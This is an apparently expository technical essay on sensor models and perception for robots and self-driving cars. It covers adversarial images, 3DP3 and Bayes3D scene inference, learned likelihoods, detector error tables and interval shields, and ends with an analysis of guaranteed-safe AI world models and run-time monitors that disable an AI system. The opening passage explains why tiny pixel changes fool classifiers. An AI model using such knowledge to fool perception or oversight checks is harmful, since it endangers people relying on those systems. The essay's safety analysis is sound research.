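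A simplified classifier shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of the same size, positive or negative, and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by one grey level in the direction that raises the total, which then rises by a million times the effect of a single change. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically shift the total by about 1,000 times that effect, the square root of a million. The attacker's changes are therefore about 1,000 times as effective as sensor noise of the same size. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation suggests why a classifier can be accurate on noisy photographs and still fail on images that differ from them by a grey level or two.

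Software that compared an image with exact renderings would be harder to fool. Suppose two road signs differ by 100 grey levels in the pixels of their symbols, and the software has an exact rendering of each. The Gaussian likelihood is higher for the closer rendering, so an attacker has to change those pixels by more than 50 grey levels on average, which anyone would notice. This protection weakens if the software must allow for dirt, fading, glare and stickers, because each sign then has many possible appearances, and the attacker only needs to bring the image closer to one appearance of the wrong sign than to any appearance of the right one.

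Jha and colleagues conclude from adversarial images that learned classifiers are fragile, and that better training cannot fix this because the software only applies "statistical correlation to patterns of pixels". The evidence for fragility is strong, but it does not show how often such failures happen when nobody is trying to cause them. A network might also rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see.

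### Where lidar and radar have the same problem

A lidar avoids most of this because it measures time. Two surfaces at the same distance return an echo after the same delay, even if one reflects 0.25 of the pulse and the other 0.5. The darker surface is more likely to return no echo, but the beam model has a component for that. Geometry determines most of the reading, so a map of walls is enough to predict it fairly well.

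The same lidar measures the strength of each echo, which is as ambiguous as a pixel value. The software can correct for distance, which it knows from the delay. But a matte surface that reflects 50% of the light and is tilted by 60° returns the same strength as one that reflects 25% and faces the sensor. The highway localization system described earlier uses echo strength successfully because its map stores the strength measured at each spot on an earlier drive, so it doesn't need to work out the material. Rain or new asphalt would make the stored values wrong.

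Materials also affect the measured range when a beam meets glass or leaves, as Rife and Li found. Radar depends more on materials. It measures distance and speed directly, but its wavelength is so long, about 4 mm in cars, that many surfaces act as mirrors. The flat side of a van can deflect the pulse away from the receiver, while a small metal corner can return a stronger echo than a person. Predicting which objects a radar will detect therefore requires knowing their detailed shape and material as well as their position.

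Neither sensor has a likelihood for categories. According to Jha and colleagues, every label after the first in the Tempe collision came from the lidar.

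## Interpreting an image by rendering it

Software can interpret a photograph by searching for a few scenes that explain it well, because summing over every scene that might explain it is infeasible. It guesses a scene, renders it, compares the result with the real image, changes the guess and repeats. Researchers call this analysis by synthesis, or inverse graphics.

The idea predates computers. Jha and colleagues credit Hermann von Helmholtz with proposing in the 1860s that human perception works by prediction. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) traces the computer version to Larry Roberts's "Blocks World" of 1963. From the 1970s the mathematician Ulf Grenander developed a general theory of patterns based on the same loop. Picture, a programming language from 2015, made the approach easier to try. The programmer writes a program that generates and renders random scenes, and general-purpose software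 searches for scenes that match a given image. That search was slow, and later systems mostly tried to speed it up.

### 3DP3: objects on a table

3DP3 (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) is a system for interpreting images from a depth camera, which records the distance to each point as well as its colour. The state is a set of household objects, each with a position and orientation.

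The system first learns each object's shape from five depth images. It divides the space around the object into small cubes and works out whether the camera saw through each cube, saw a surface in it, or couldn't see it. Hidden cubes keep a 50% probability of being solid. The learned shapes overlapped the true ones by 92% to 98%.

The prior over scenes reflects that objects often lie flat on other objects. A diagram called a scene graph records what rests on what. Five objects can form 1,296 such graphs, and the software treats them all as equally likely before it processes the image.

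To score a scene, the software renders a depth image of it and turns every pixel into a point in space. It does the same with the real depth image. Each real point then has the density

C/B + (1 − C)·n / (K·(4/3)·π·r³)

and the likelihood is the product over all the real points. Here n is the number of rendered points within a distance r of the real one, K is the total number of rendered points, and B is the volume of the scene. C is the share of outliers, points that may lie anywhere in that volume, so C/B does the same job as the random component of the beam mixture.

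Suppose the volume is 1 m³, C is 0.1, r is 1 cm, and the rendering has 10,000 points. A real point on a correctly placed surface might have 20 rendered points within 1 cm, and so a density of 430 per cubic metre. A point with none nearby has a density of 0.1. Each point that the scene explains therefore makes the likelihood about 4,300 times higher than if that point had no rendered points nearby, and no stray point can reduce a scene's likelihood to zero.

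### The search and its results

In the tests on real images, the software was given the number and identity of the objects. It started from pose estimates by DenseFusion, a neural network from 2019, and improved each pose separately. Then it ran a Markov chain Monte Carlo search, which proposes thousands of random changes to the scene. Some changes nudge an object, and others alter the scene graph without moving any object, for example by recording that a clamp rests on a box. The software sometimes accepts a change that makes the scene less probable, so that over a long run it visits each scene in proportion to its posterior probability.

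Gothoskar and colleagues used 2,949 real images from YCB-Video, a standard test set with 21 household objects. They measured the average distance between the object's surface in its estimated pose and its surface in its true pose. The table gives the share of poses for which this distance was within each of three limits, averaged over the 21 objects.

| Error limit | 3DP3 | 3DP3 without contacts | DenseFusion |
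|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| 1 cm | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| 2 cm | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Rendering made roughly correct poses more precise but hardly changed how many were off by more than 2 cm. Most of the gain came from comparing renderings with the image, and knowledge about contacts added a little.

A second test used 2,000 synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints and partly hidden objects, and 3DP3's search started without DenseFusion's help. When an object was partly out of the picture, 3DP3 placed it within 0.5 cm half of the time, compared with 4% for DenseFusion. When another object stood in front, 3DP3 achieved this 37% of the time and DenseFusion 25%, though 3DP3 did worse than DenseFusion on two of the five objects, a cracker box and a sugar box. 3DP3 was also about 20 times slower.

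*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) addressed the speed. It places one object at a time, scoring a coarse grid of object types, positions and angles, sampling cells according to their scores, and searching those cells more finely. It renders 2,048 scenes at once on a graphics card. It also estimates the outlier share and the noise level. With only one object placed, most of the image counts as outliers, and the estimated share falls as further objects explain more of it. When the noise level was fixed at a low value, the system misidentified more objects in noisy images.

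In synthetic videos, Bayes3D tracked a camera moving around a single object, processing 14 to 104 frames per second depending on image size. It was given the camera's initial position. Some position errors were only 0.02 mm, which is finer than an ordinary depth camera can measure, so errors on real images would be larger.

### What a reader can check

A system like 3DP3 returns a scene that a person or a program can inspect, whereas a detector returns a label and a score. For instance, 3DP3's model lets objects pass through one another, so a separate program could reject any scene where two objects overlap. The points that the scene does not explain, called the residual, show where to look for a mistake.

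The software's most useful property is that it can score alternative interpretations of an image, including ones with objects the camera cannot see. Gothoskar and colleagues gave 3DP3 an image of a cracker box and a 90% prior probability that a mug was also in the scene. No mug was visible, so if there was one, the box had to be hiding it. If the box hides a fraction h of the places where the mug could be, the odds that the mug is present fall from 9:1 to 9h:1.

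The system estimated the probability at 37%, which corresponds to a hidden share of about 6.5%. Moving the box closer to the camera, so that it hid more, raised the estimate to 63%. Each estimate came from only 20 samples, so it has a standard error of about 0.11, but the change is in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. A detector that reports only visible objects would have returned "box" in both cases.

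### Systems since 2024

Both systems and their main competitor are now outdated. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025), the report of an annual competition, found that methods could locate objects they had never seen in training almost as accurately as familiar ones. Some took less than a second per image, but this was still too slow for real-time use. The comparison with DenseFusion therefore no longer shows whether explicit rendering beats neural networks.

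FoundationPose, a widely used pose estimator, still renders an object in a guessed pose, but a trained network compares the rendering with the image. *PhysMind* (2026) uses FoundationPose to turn videos into simulations for answering questions about collisions. In one test, a tracker that matches image features replaced FoundationPose after the first frame, and the scores changed by at most 1.6 points. So tracking in those videos did not require rendering.

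Gaussian splatting, a rendering method introduced in 2023, represents a scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. A pixel's colour is the sum of the colours of the blobs along its line of sight, each weighted by its opacity and dimmed by the blobs in front of it. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of their colours. According to *GCC* (2025), a desktop graphics card can render such scenes in full HD at 30 frames per second or more. A pixel's colour also changes smoothly when a blob moves, so software can calculate which way to move each blob to reduce the error instead of trying random changes.

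*GSGTrack* (2024) uses this to build a model of an object from ordinary video while tracking it. It needs the object's outline and size only in the first frame. *Stipple* (2026) reconstructs a new environment in seconds, using camera positions from a separate tracker that combines cameras and inertial sensors.

These systems return a cloud of blobs that doesn't record where the cup ends and the table begins, so their output is less useful for checking than 3DP3's list of objects. Gradient descent also gives a single best fit without any probabilities. *Rendering-Aware Bayesian 3D Gaussian Splatting with Native Uncertainty and Adaptive Complexity Control* (2026) puts a prior on the blobs to recover a posterior, but its experiments use a hybrid implementation that only approximates the full Bayesian model.

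Language models can now guess the scene too. The agent in *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) writes a program that builds a scene, runs it, checks the rendered image and edits the program. The program describes the scene explicitly, but the agent's visual check is not a likelihood, so it doesn't give the probability that a different scene is the right one.

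### Good fits to wrong scenes

*4DCodeBench* (2026) tests such agents on 100 real videos and 100 from physics simulations. For the real videos, the rendered video can be compared with the original but not with the true scene, because there is no record of the true geometry over time. A car on the road has the same limitation. The simulated videos allow both comparisons.

A rendered scene can fit the image very well and still be wrong. Bayes3D's tests included scenes with a hammer or a dumbbell partly hidden behind a box, sometimes positioned so that either would look the same. In those cases the system correctly divides its probability between the two, but only because its object library contains both. If the dumbbell were missing from the library, the system would assign all its probability to the hammer.

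An unfamiliar object that is fully visible causes a similar error. Suppose it produces 1,000 depth points, and the closest shape in the library can explain 600 of them. With the factor of 4,300 per point from the earlier example, the scene with the wrong object is about 10²¹⁸⁰ times as probable as one that leaves all 1,000 points unexplained. A separate test could detect the error by looking for clusters among the remaining 400 points. The test is needed because the likelihood is the same whether those points form the shape of a hand or are scattered across the image.

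The tolerance r has to be a compromise. With r at 1 cm, moving a flat face with 1,000 points by 3 mm along the line of sight lowers the likelihood by a factor of about 10⁴¹. If the learned shape is 3 mm too thick, the likelihood will favor a position that is 3 mm wrong just as strongly, because the points share that error. Raising r to 3 cm reduces the factor to about 20,000. But most of a mug's handle then lies within 3 cm of its body, so the handle's points no longer greatly lower the likelihood of a mug that faces the wrong way.

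Bayes3D infers the noise level instead of having someone set it by hand, but a high noise estimate can hide a bad fit. Measuring the camera's noise separately can help catch this. If the measured noise is 2 mm and Bayes3D infers 8 mm, the excess probably comes from a wrong shape or pose.

The search may also miss the correct scene. With a library of 19 objects, six resting faces, a 50 × 50 grid of positions and 36 angles, there are about 10 million ways to choose and place one object, or 5,000 batches of 2,048, and about 10²¹ ways to choose and place three. Bayes3D therefore searches from coarse to fine and adds objects one at a time. If no samples remain in the correct coarse cell after an early stage, the finer stages can't recover it. The reported probabilities cover only the scenes that the search visited.

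### Pixels, depth or features

The designers of each of these systems had to choose which quantity to predict. Predicting pixels makes the likelihood far too sharp, as the previous section explained. 3DP3 has a version for colour images that takes half a second per frame, but Gothoskar and colleagues tested it on simple synthetic scenes, where the software can render the colours accurately.

3DP3 works on real images with a simple likelihood because it predicts depth, so it doesn't have to model paint or lighting. But depth can't distinguish two soup cans of the same size with different labels, so for real scenes 3DP3 relies on either being given the object types or using a trained detector that takes colour as input.

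*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) predicts features. Pretrained networks estimate the depth and motion of every pixel, and the model explains the resulting moving points as small pieces of matter, grouped into clusters that move together. It has no library of objects, so it treats an unfamiliar object as another cluster. It can find a camouflaged object by its motion, and Li and colleagues report that on ordinary videos it matches trackers trained for the task. It runs on a single graphics card, but it keeps only one sample of the posterior, which doesn't show whether a different grouping was almost as probable.

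The networks are now part of the sensor, so if the depth network is wrong about a mirror, the world model receives a false measurement. Weighting that measurement correctly requires a model of the network's errors. The next section covers how to learn such models.

### Predicting the detector's output

Jha and colleagues work at a higher level, predicting the outputs of learned detectors. They consider a car with a safety monitor, a conventional program that checks each planned action against the world model and overrides unsafe ones. Engineers know how to verify such a program, so the car's safety depends on the model. Jha and colleagues allow the model to rule out some safe actions, but they require that any action that is safe in the model also be safe in the world.

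In their design, called model-centred assurance, the model predicts each detector's next output. If the actual output differs only a little from the prediction, the software adjusts the model slightly. A large difference is a surprise, and a second layer of software with general knowledge decides what to do. It can ignore a sensor for a while, revise the model, or move the car, for example into the shade of a truck if the sun is dazzling the camera. The second layer also tries to prevent surprises. If a truck blocks the view, it adds a "ghost" vehicle behind the truck with a low probability, so that the car doesn't commit to a manoeuvre that would be dangerous if a vehicle were there. The mug calculation shows how software could work out that probability.

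In the 2020 paper they leave it to experiment to decide what level the model should predict, though they expect something like a detector's output to work well. In slides for a 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues argue that pixels and lidar points are too low a level because, for example, colour is irrelevant, so the model needs some abstraction. A car's colour has no bearing on whether to brake for it, and a model that predicted pixels would have to predict the colour correctly. But the argument is weak against predicting lidar ranges, which contain no colour.

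Checking predictions against detected objects instead of raw sensor readings can miss dangerous faults, as an example from Jha and colleagues shows. If the detectors cannot see red cars, the model contains no red cars, predicts none, and receives reports of none, so there is no surprise until the collision. Jha and colleagues would rule out such faults in advance by running the perception software on a few million miles of simulated driving and comparing its model with the simulated world. That works if the simulator contains whatever the detectors cannot see. Predicting raw ranges would also catch the fault on the road, because the lidar would measure 20 m to the red car where the model predicts 60 m of empty road. A car can check both levels.

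They also argue that the second layer can only make the model more cautious, and so safer. This is true of ghosts, but not of the earlier example of the van with a bicycle painted on its rear. There, the second layer dismisses the detection because bicycles aren't allowed on motorways, and the same rule would remove a real person cycling there illegally from the model.

The 2020 paper contains no case study. According to the slides, Jha and his collaborators have since obtained some experimental validation, but the slides include no results. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the design but report no experiment with it, and they list assured perception among the longer-term challenges. For the near term, they recommend layers of simpler safeguards, such as automatic emergency braking, which needs only a basic sensor and a model of how the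 vehicle moves.

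## Likelihoods learned by neural networks

When a neural network turns raw data into depths, features or labels, the filter needs the probability of each output given each state. Engineers cannot derive these probabilities from optics, so they estimate them from examples in which they know both the state and the output. Estimation methods differ in what engineers can still test afterwards.

### Learning the density

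A conditional normalizing flow is a network that returns a probability density for any reading in any state. For each state x it defines an invertible function g that turns the reading z into a number u, and training makes u follow a standard Gaussian. The density of the reading is then

p(z|x) = φ(g(z; x)) · |dg/dz|

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The slope of g corrects for stretching, so the total probability is always one. The simplest choice, g = (z − μ(x))/σ(x), is a Gaussian sensor model with a learned mean and standard deviation, and deeper flows can represent skewed or multi-peaked errors. Training maximises the average of log p(z|x) over recorded pairs of state and reading.

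The network's weights have no physical meaning, but its output is easy to test. An engineer can take new readings in known states, convert them to u, and check that in each state u has a mean of zero, a standard deviation of one and Gaussian tails. Training the sensor model separately also makes it easier to compare particle filters. *NormFlowSDE* (2026) gives three filters the same kind of flow with the same training, so the sensor model can't explain much of the difference in their results.

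A camera image has too many pixels to model its density well directly. *Conditional Measurement Density Estimation in Sequential Monte Carlo via Normalizing Flow* (2022) and *Normalizing Flow-based Differentiable Particle Filters* (2024) compress the image into a few features and use the density of those features to approximate the image's likelihood. The filter then can't use any information the compression discards. If the compression is trained only to maximise this density, it can do so by shrinking the features. Shrinking 64 features by a factor of ten multiplies their density by 10⁶⁴ without making any state easier to recognise.

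### A ratio from a classifier

Simulation-based inference covers methods for simulators that can generate readings but whose likelihood nobody can calculate. One version trains a classifier. The engineer draws states from a prior and simulates a reading for each, which gives matched pairs, then shuffles the readings to get an equal number of mismatched pairs. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability it gave to the right answer. If d is the ideal classifier's probability that a pair is matched, then

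d / (1 − d) = p(z|x) / p(z)

The denominator is the same for every state, so this ratio can replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule. An output of 0.98 means the reading is 49 times as probable in this state as on average.

Unlike a flow, a learned ratio isn't guaranteed to give probabilities that add up to 1. An engineer can check this by averaging the ratio for one state over the shuffled readings, which should give 1. Strong evidence is hard to learn accurately, because ratios of 1,000 and 10,000 correspond to network outputs of 0.9990 and 0.9999, and that difference hardly affects the training score.

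### Training inside the filter

A third method trains the sensor model on the error of the filter's final estimate. The software runs a particle filter on a recorded sequence, compares the estimate with the true state, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Brady, Cox and colleagues (2025) explain in *PyDPF* that gradient methods cannot do this with a standard particle filter. The obstacle is the resampling step, which either copies a particle or drops it, so a small change in a weight has either no effect or a sudden one. Differentiable particle filters modify that step.

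*Denoising Particle Filters* (2026) reports that training on sequences takes a lot of computation and tends to overfit to the order of events in them. Its method trains the motion and sensor models on single steps instead, with similar or better accuracy, and can add an outside sensor model without retraining.

Like tuning by hand, training on the final error can make the sensor model compensate for a mistake in the world model. If a robot's position wanders at random, a Kalman filter's long-run gain depends only on the ratio Q/R. Suppose the range finder's errors have a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the world model assumes disturbances half as large as the real ones. Training on position error alone would set the sensor model's standard deviation to 10 cm, because that restores the best gain. The estimates would be as accurate as possible, but the computed uncertainty would be half the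 real one.

*Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that engineers should evaluate each learned component separately. It describes a system by Li and Waslander that keeps the known equations of motion, learns the camera measurements and their covariances, and trains on both the measurements and the final estimate.

*DiffPF* (Wan and Zhao, 2025) removes the likelihood. A diffusion model, a network that generates samples by removing noise step by step, produces the new particles directly from the predicted particles and the sensor reading. Wan and Zhao report 26% better accuracy than earlier differentiable filters on recordings from a car, but their method has no separate sensor model to test.

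### Counting a detector's mistakes

The easiest model to inspect is the table of a detector's labels that the first section described. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, built one for automatic braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, a network reports in each image whether it sees one, and the car brakes only if it does. They estimate the detection probability in three steps:

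- Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, and count detections in each.
- Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each bin, a range that contains the true average probability at least as often as its stated confidence. For 95% confidence in ten bins together, each interval needs 99.5%.
- Widen each interval by the amount that a fitted logistic curve changes within the bin, because the detector is better at the near edge than at the far edge.

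In a synthetic test, the detection probability falls from 92.4% at 10 m to 88.1% at 15 m. If 900 of 1,000 images from this distance bin contain a detection, the 99.5% interval is about 87% to 92%. Widening the interval at each end by the 4.3-point difference across the bin gives 83% to 97%, which covers the detection probability at every distance in the bin. A verification program then finds the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision that the intervals allow.

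Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with the detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images in 500 slow approaches to a parked car. In another 500 runs, which started 50 m away at 20 m/s, the car with the braking system crashed 330 times. The computed range contained the measured safety rate for every bin width they tried. Without the confidence intervals and widening, the range never contained the measured rate. With the confidence intervals alone, it contained the rate only for narrow bins.

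The guarantee assumes that the logistic curve changes at least as much within each bin as the real detection probability. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their tests and leave the theoretical analysis to future work. The statistics also treat images as independent, although each approach contributes roughly nine of the about 4,300 images in a 5 m bin, and neighbouring images look alike.

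The braking model has the same weakness because it samples each detection independently given the distance. If the detection probability is between 45% and 55%, the probability of ten misses in a row is at most 0.25% under the model. But if the detector either recognises an obstacle every time or misses it every time, that probability is about 50%. The obstacle was always the same red Toyota, so the experiment provides little evidence about other obstacles.

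### When conditions shift

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses similar intervals while the system runs. Its shield is a program that keeps a range of beliefs instead of a single belief, and blocks any action whose probability of being safe might fall below a threshold β.

In their worked example, the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60% before a reading. The detector returns this label 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. The least favourable values give the lowest posterior for state 1, 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%, and the most favourable give the highest, 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it only if β is at most 54%.

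The shield was tested in simulations of an aircraft taxiing by camera and of a robot avoiding obstacles. Each setting had 200 runs, and the intervals used a significance level of 0.05. The comparison shield used the same data but a single belief. Each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action.

| Test | Detector's error rates | Single belief: failed / stuck | Range of beliefs: failed / stuck |
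|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Random within the intervals | 35.5% / 15.5% | 25.5% / 21.5% |
| Taxiing | Worst found within the intervals | 37.5% / 14% | 27% / 34.5% |
| Obstacles | Random within the intervals | 16% / 52% | 6% / 80% |
| Obstacles | Worst found within the intervals | 12% / 56% | 8% / 78% |

Using a range of beliefs reduced failures, but usually left more runs stuck, and it was too slow for the two larger test problems. The proven guarantee is much weaker than the measured safety. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe over the 20 steps of taxiing is at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, while 66% to 73% of runs avoided failure. A 99% guarantee would require β = 0.9995.

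Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways conditions can change. In a control shift, a new controller visits some states more often than the old one. This doesn't affect the table, because each row describes the detector in one state. In a deployment shift, the detector's error rates within a state change, for instance in rain.

These intervals give limited protection when conditions change at deployment, because their width reflects only the number of samples. With 90 detections in 100 images, the 95% interval is 82% to 95%. With 9,000 in 10,000, it is 89.4% to 90.6%. If rain lowers the true rate to 85%, the first interval still contains it and the second does not, so collecting more dry-weather data makes the guarantee more likely to fail in rain. Engineers have to measure the rates in rain or widen the intervals by a stated amount. The experiments did not test this, since even the worst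 error rates stayed within the intervals.

### Surprise in learned world models

A learned world model compresses its readings into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use such a model to reject bad sensor data. They measure surprise as the KL divergence between the distribution of the latent state given the history and the new reading, and its distribution given the history alone. This measure plays the role that the innovation plays in a Kalman filter.

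With several sensors, the software searches for the combination that gives the least surprise and ignores the rest. In CARLA, the method kept driving scores high with up to five failed sensors by switching them off. With a single camera, the software rejects an image if the model's reconstruction of it is more than five standard deviations worse than normal, and relies on the model's predictions instead. Rejecting corrupted frames raised an average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 on Cosmos, a model that generates video.

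The multi-sensor tests always left at least one sensor intact, so they don't cover fog that affects every sensor. Choosing the least surprising sensors also favours those that agree with the prediction, which is a mistake when the prediction is wrong, as it was on Hitomi. The single-camera test avoids that problem by judging each image without its history, but it may reject a clear image of something the model has never seen.

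Some models estimate their own uncertainty by comparing several networks' predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed, but the gap between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the camera rose as soon as the car entered the zone.

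Cao and Bansal's safety filter uses that gap to set how far the true latent state might be from the prediction, then acts on the worst case within that distance. In 480 runs on a robot arm, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the next-best filter when camera images arrived late. At the settings they used, the theorem behind it shows only that, with 75% probability, the gap exceeds the allowed distance in at most 45% of steps, plus a margin that shrinks over longer runs. Cao and Bansal say the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

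If compression leaves an object out of the latent state, no measure of surprise in that state can reveal it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, placed a block in a maze where a world model steered a ball. The block was visible in the images, but the latent state was practically identical wherever the block stood. They calibrated a safety filter on held-out examples to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. It accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those where the block caused the danger. A separate network trained only on safety labels reduced the 15.3% to 2.9%.

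### Calibration by simulation

Simulation-based calibration tests whether software computes posteriors correctly. The engineer draws a state from the prior, simulates a reading from that state, computes the posterior and records where the drawn state falls in it. Over many repetitions, the drawn state should fall below the posterior's 10th percentile 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentile.

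Like a NEES test on simulated data, this check can expose a bad approximation but not a wrong simulator. If the simulator gives a range finder a standard deviation of 5 cm and the real figure is 10 cm, software that computes exact posteriors for the simulator still passes. With a vague prior and one real reading, its 90% intervals contain the true distance only 59% of the time. A network that ignores the reading and returns the prior passes too, so engineers also have to check that readings narrow the posterior.

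Repeating the test with recorded readings and surveyed states does check the model against the world, but only in the conditions of the recordings.

### High density for unfamiliar images

A learned density doesn't always give low values to unfamiliar readings. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those in the training data.

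A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose training images consist of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values. The sum of their squares averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. An image of all zeros has a sum of 0, far outside that range, yet its density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical training image. A test that flags densities that are too high as well as too low would catch it, just as the two-sided NIS test flags innovations that are too small as well as too large. But it would miss an unfamiliar image with a typical density.

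Later work suggests that better training won't remove the problem. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2020 that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what a picture shows. Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argued in 2021 that even a perfect density model can't guarantee anomaly detection, because rescaling the pixel values unevenly changes which images have the highest density without changing how common any of them is.

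### What verification can bound

Neural-network verification proves statements about a network's output for every input in a defined set. One method calculates the range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the previous layer. For example, a network might take inputs a and b between 0 and 1 and output max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2. The real maximum is 1, because the two terms cannot both be positive. The bound is valid but loose, and tighter methods take more computation.

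A proof about a learned sensor model could establish that the predicted standard deviation is never below 1 cm for any distance up to 30 m, or that a small change in the state never changes the likelihood by more than a given factor. It can't establish that real readings follow the predicted density, because that also depends on the sensor and its surroundings. The engineer also has to define mathematically the set of inputs the proof covers, which is easy for a range of distances but hard for "all images of wet roads".

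### Physics with a capped correction

A hybrid model limits what the network can get wrong. Physics gives the expected reading, and a network trained on the remaining errors adds a correction that the software cuts off at a fixed limit. For a lidar, the expected reading is the ray-cast distance z*, and the model is

z = z* + c(x) + noise, with c(x) between −5 cm and +5 cm

The table gives made-up but plausible numbers for three surfaces. The last three columns show how far the model's expected reading is from the sensor's real average.

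| Surface | Real bias | Network's output | Physics only | Capped network | Uncapped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark panel, in the training data | 4 cm | 3.5 cm | 4 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Wet sign, not in the training data | 1 cm | −40 cm | 1 cm | 6 cm | 41 cm |
| Window, echo from the room behind | 300 cm | 0 cm | 300 cm | 300 cm | 300 cm |

If bench tests show that the physics model alone is within 5 cm on average for ordinary opaque surfaces, the capped model is within 10 cm on average for those surfaces, whatever the network returns. Engineers can establish this bound without analysing the network, and they can test the physics separately by setting the correction to zero. They could include the 10 cm as a bias when calculating a protection level, as in satellite navigation.

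The leftover bias doesn't average out over repeated readings. If the network also sets the noise level, that level needs a lower limit, or the filter could become nearly certain of a wrong distance. A cap large enough for the window would have to allow a 3 m correction, which would make the bound useless. Someone has to add a separate mixture component for the window.

This design needs a physical formula that is already nearly right. Ray casting provides one for lidar ranges. No such formula predicts the camera image for "a person 20 m ahead", because the expected image depends on the scene prior. In that case, a table of how often the detector gives each output is easier to test.

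## Whether guaranteed-safe AI can rest on sensor models

The guarantees in guaranteed-safe AI hold relative to a world model, so they depend on the sensor model inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this dependence in a few short passages, whose claims are specific enough to test.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it:

- Level 0: no explicit model. The assumptions stay implicit in the training data.
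- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking that it takes models written by people seriously enough.
- Level 3: causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no model at all. The safety specification must hold in every possible world.

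The beam mixture and the error models of satellite navigation fit Level 3, because experts can read and dispute every assumption in them. The learned world models in the previous section are at Level 1. The photon noise model of a pixel could plausibly fit Level 4, because its variance follows from physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to audit the model, or a program to monitor it at run time, because its assumptions may hold only part of the time. The monitor can disable the AI system if it finds signs that the model is inaccurate. In their self-driving example, a backup system then takes over, because a moving car still needs a controller. The backup has a smaller safety specification, and its world model assumes less about the surroundings.

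### A sensor that could return anything

Developers can use different levels for different parts of one system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, in a parenthetical remark, modelling sensors at Level 5, a level of rigour they consider impossible for social phenomena.

Taken literally, this would make the sensors useless, because a Level 5 guarantee has to hold for every way a sensor could behave, including always returning "clear". A car with that sensor avoids obstacles only if it brakes on "clear", so only a car that never drives could meet the guarantee.

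Bayes' rule shows how much each assumption about the sensor contributes. Suppose an obstacle is present 1% of the time and, when the road is empty, the sensor reports an obstacle at most 5% of the time. The table gives the highest possible probability of an obstacle after a "clear" reading.

| What the proof assumes about missed obstacles | Worst-case probability after "clear" |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
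| At most 1 in 10 | 1 in 940 |
| Nothing | 1 in 95 |
| Nothing, and nothing about false alarms either | Certain |

If there is no limit on misses, the reading is useless, because the probability was already 1 in 100 without it. If there is no limit on false alarms either, the sensor might return "clear" only when there is an obstacle.

Level 5 does work for claims that don't depend on a correct reading. For instance, a verifier can prove that the software never sends the motor more than a set current, whatever number the sensor returns. It also works for a few sensors among many. Advanced RAIM tolerates any error from a faulty satellite, but only because it has error models for the others. Dalrymple and colleagues may have meant something like this, or a sensor with a proof about its physical design, but they don't develop the remark.

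### An error budget for each step

In a footnote, the same researchers give a simple way to allow for a wrong world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved the system safe for n steps relative to the model. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

because the proof applies whenever the model holds at every step.

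A car that updates its decisions ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the chance of a model error is 3.5% within an hour and 25% within eight hours. These are the chances that the proof stops applying, not accident rates, because many model errors would cause no accident. Reducing the hourly chance to 1 in 10,000 requires an ε of about 3 in a billion. Supporting that figure takes about 30,000 hours of operation without a model error, by the rule for rare errors given earlier.

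The formula also needs a definition of "wrong", because a probabilistic model is rarely exactly right. One precise definition uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the modelled and real distributions are within ε of each other, there is a way to pair their outcomes so that the two differ with probability at most ε per step, and the formula follows.

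By that definition, a very good sensor model fails almost at once. Suppose the true standard deviation of a range finder's noise differs from the modelled one by 1%, about the precision that 5,000 test readings give. The distance between the two Gaussians is about 0.5%, so the bound falls below 50% after 14 seconds. Reducing ε to 3 in a billion would require knowing the standard deviation to 6 parts in a billion, which would take more than 10¹⁶ readings.

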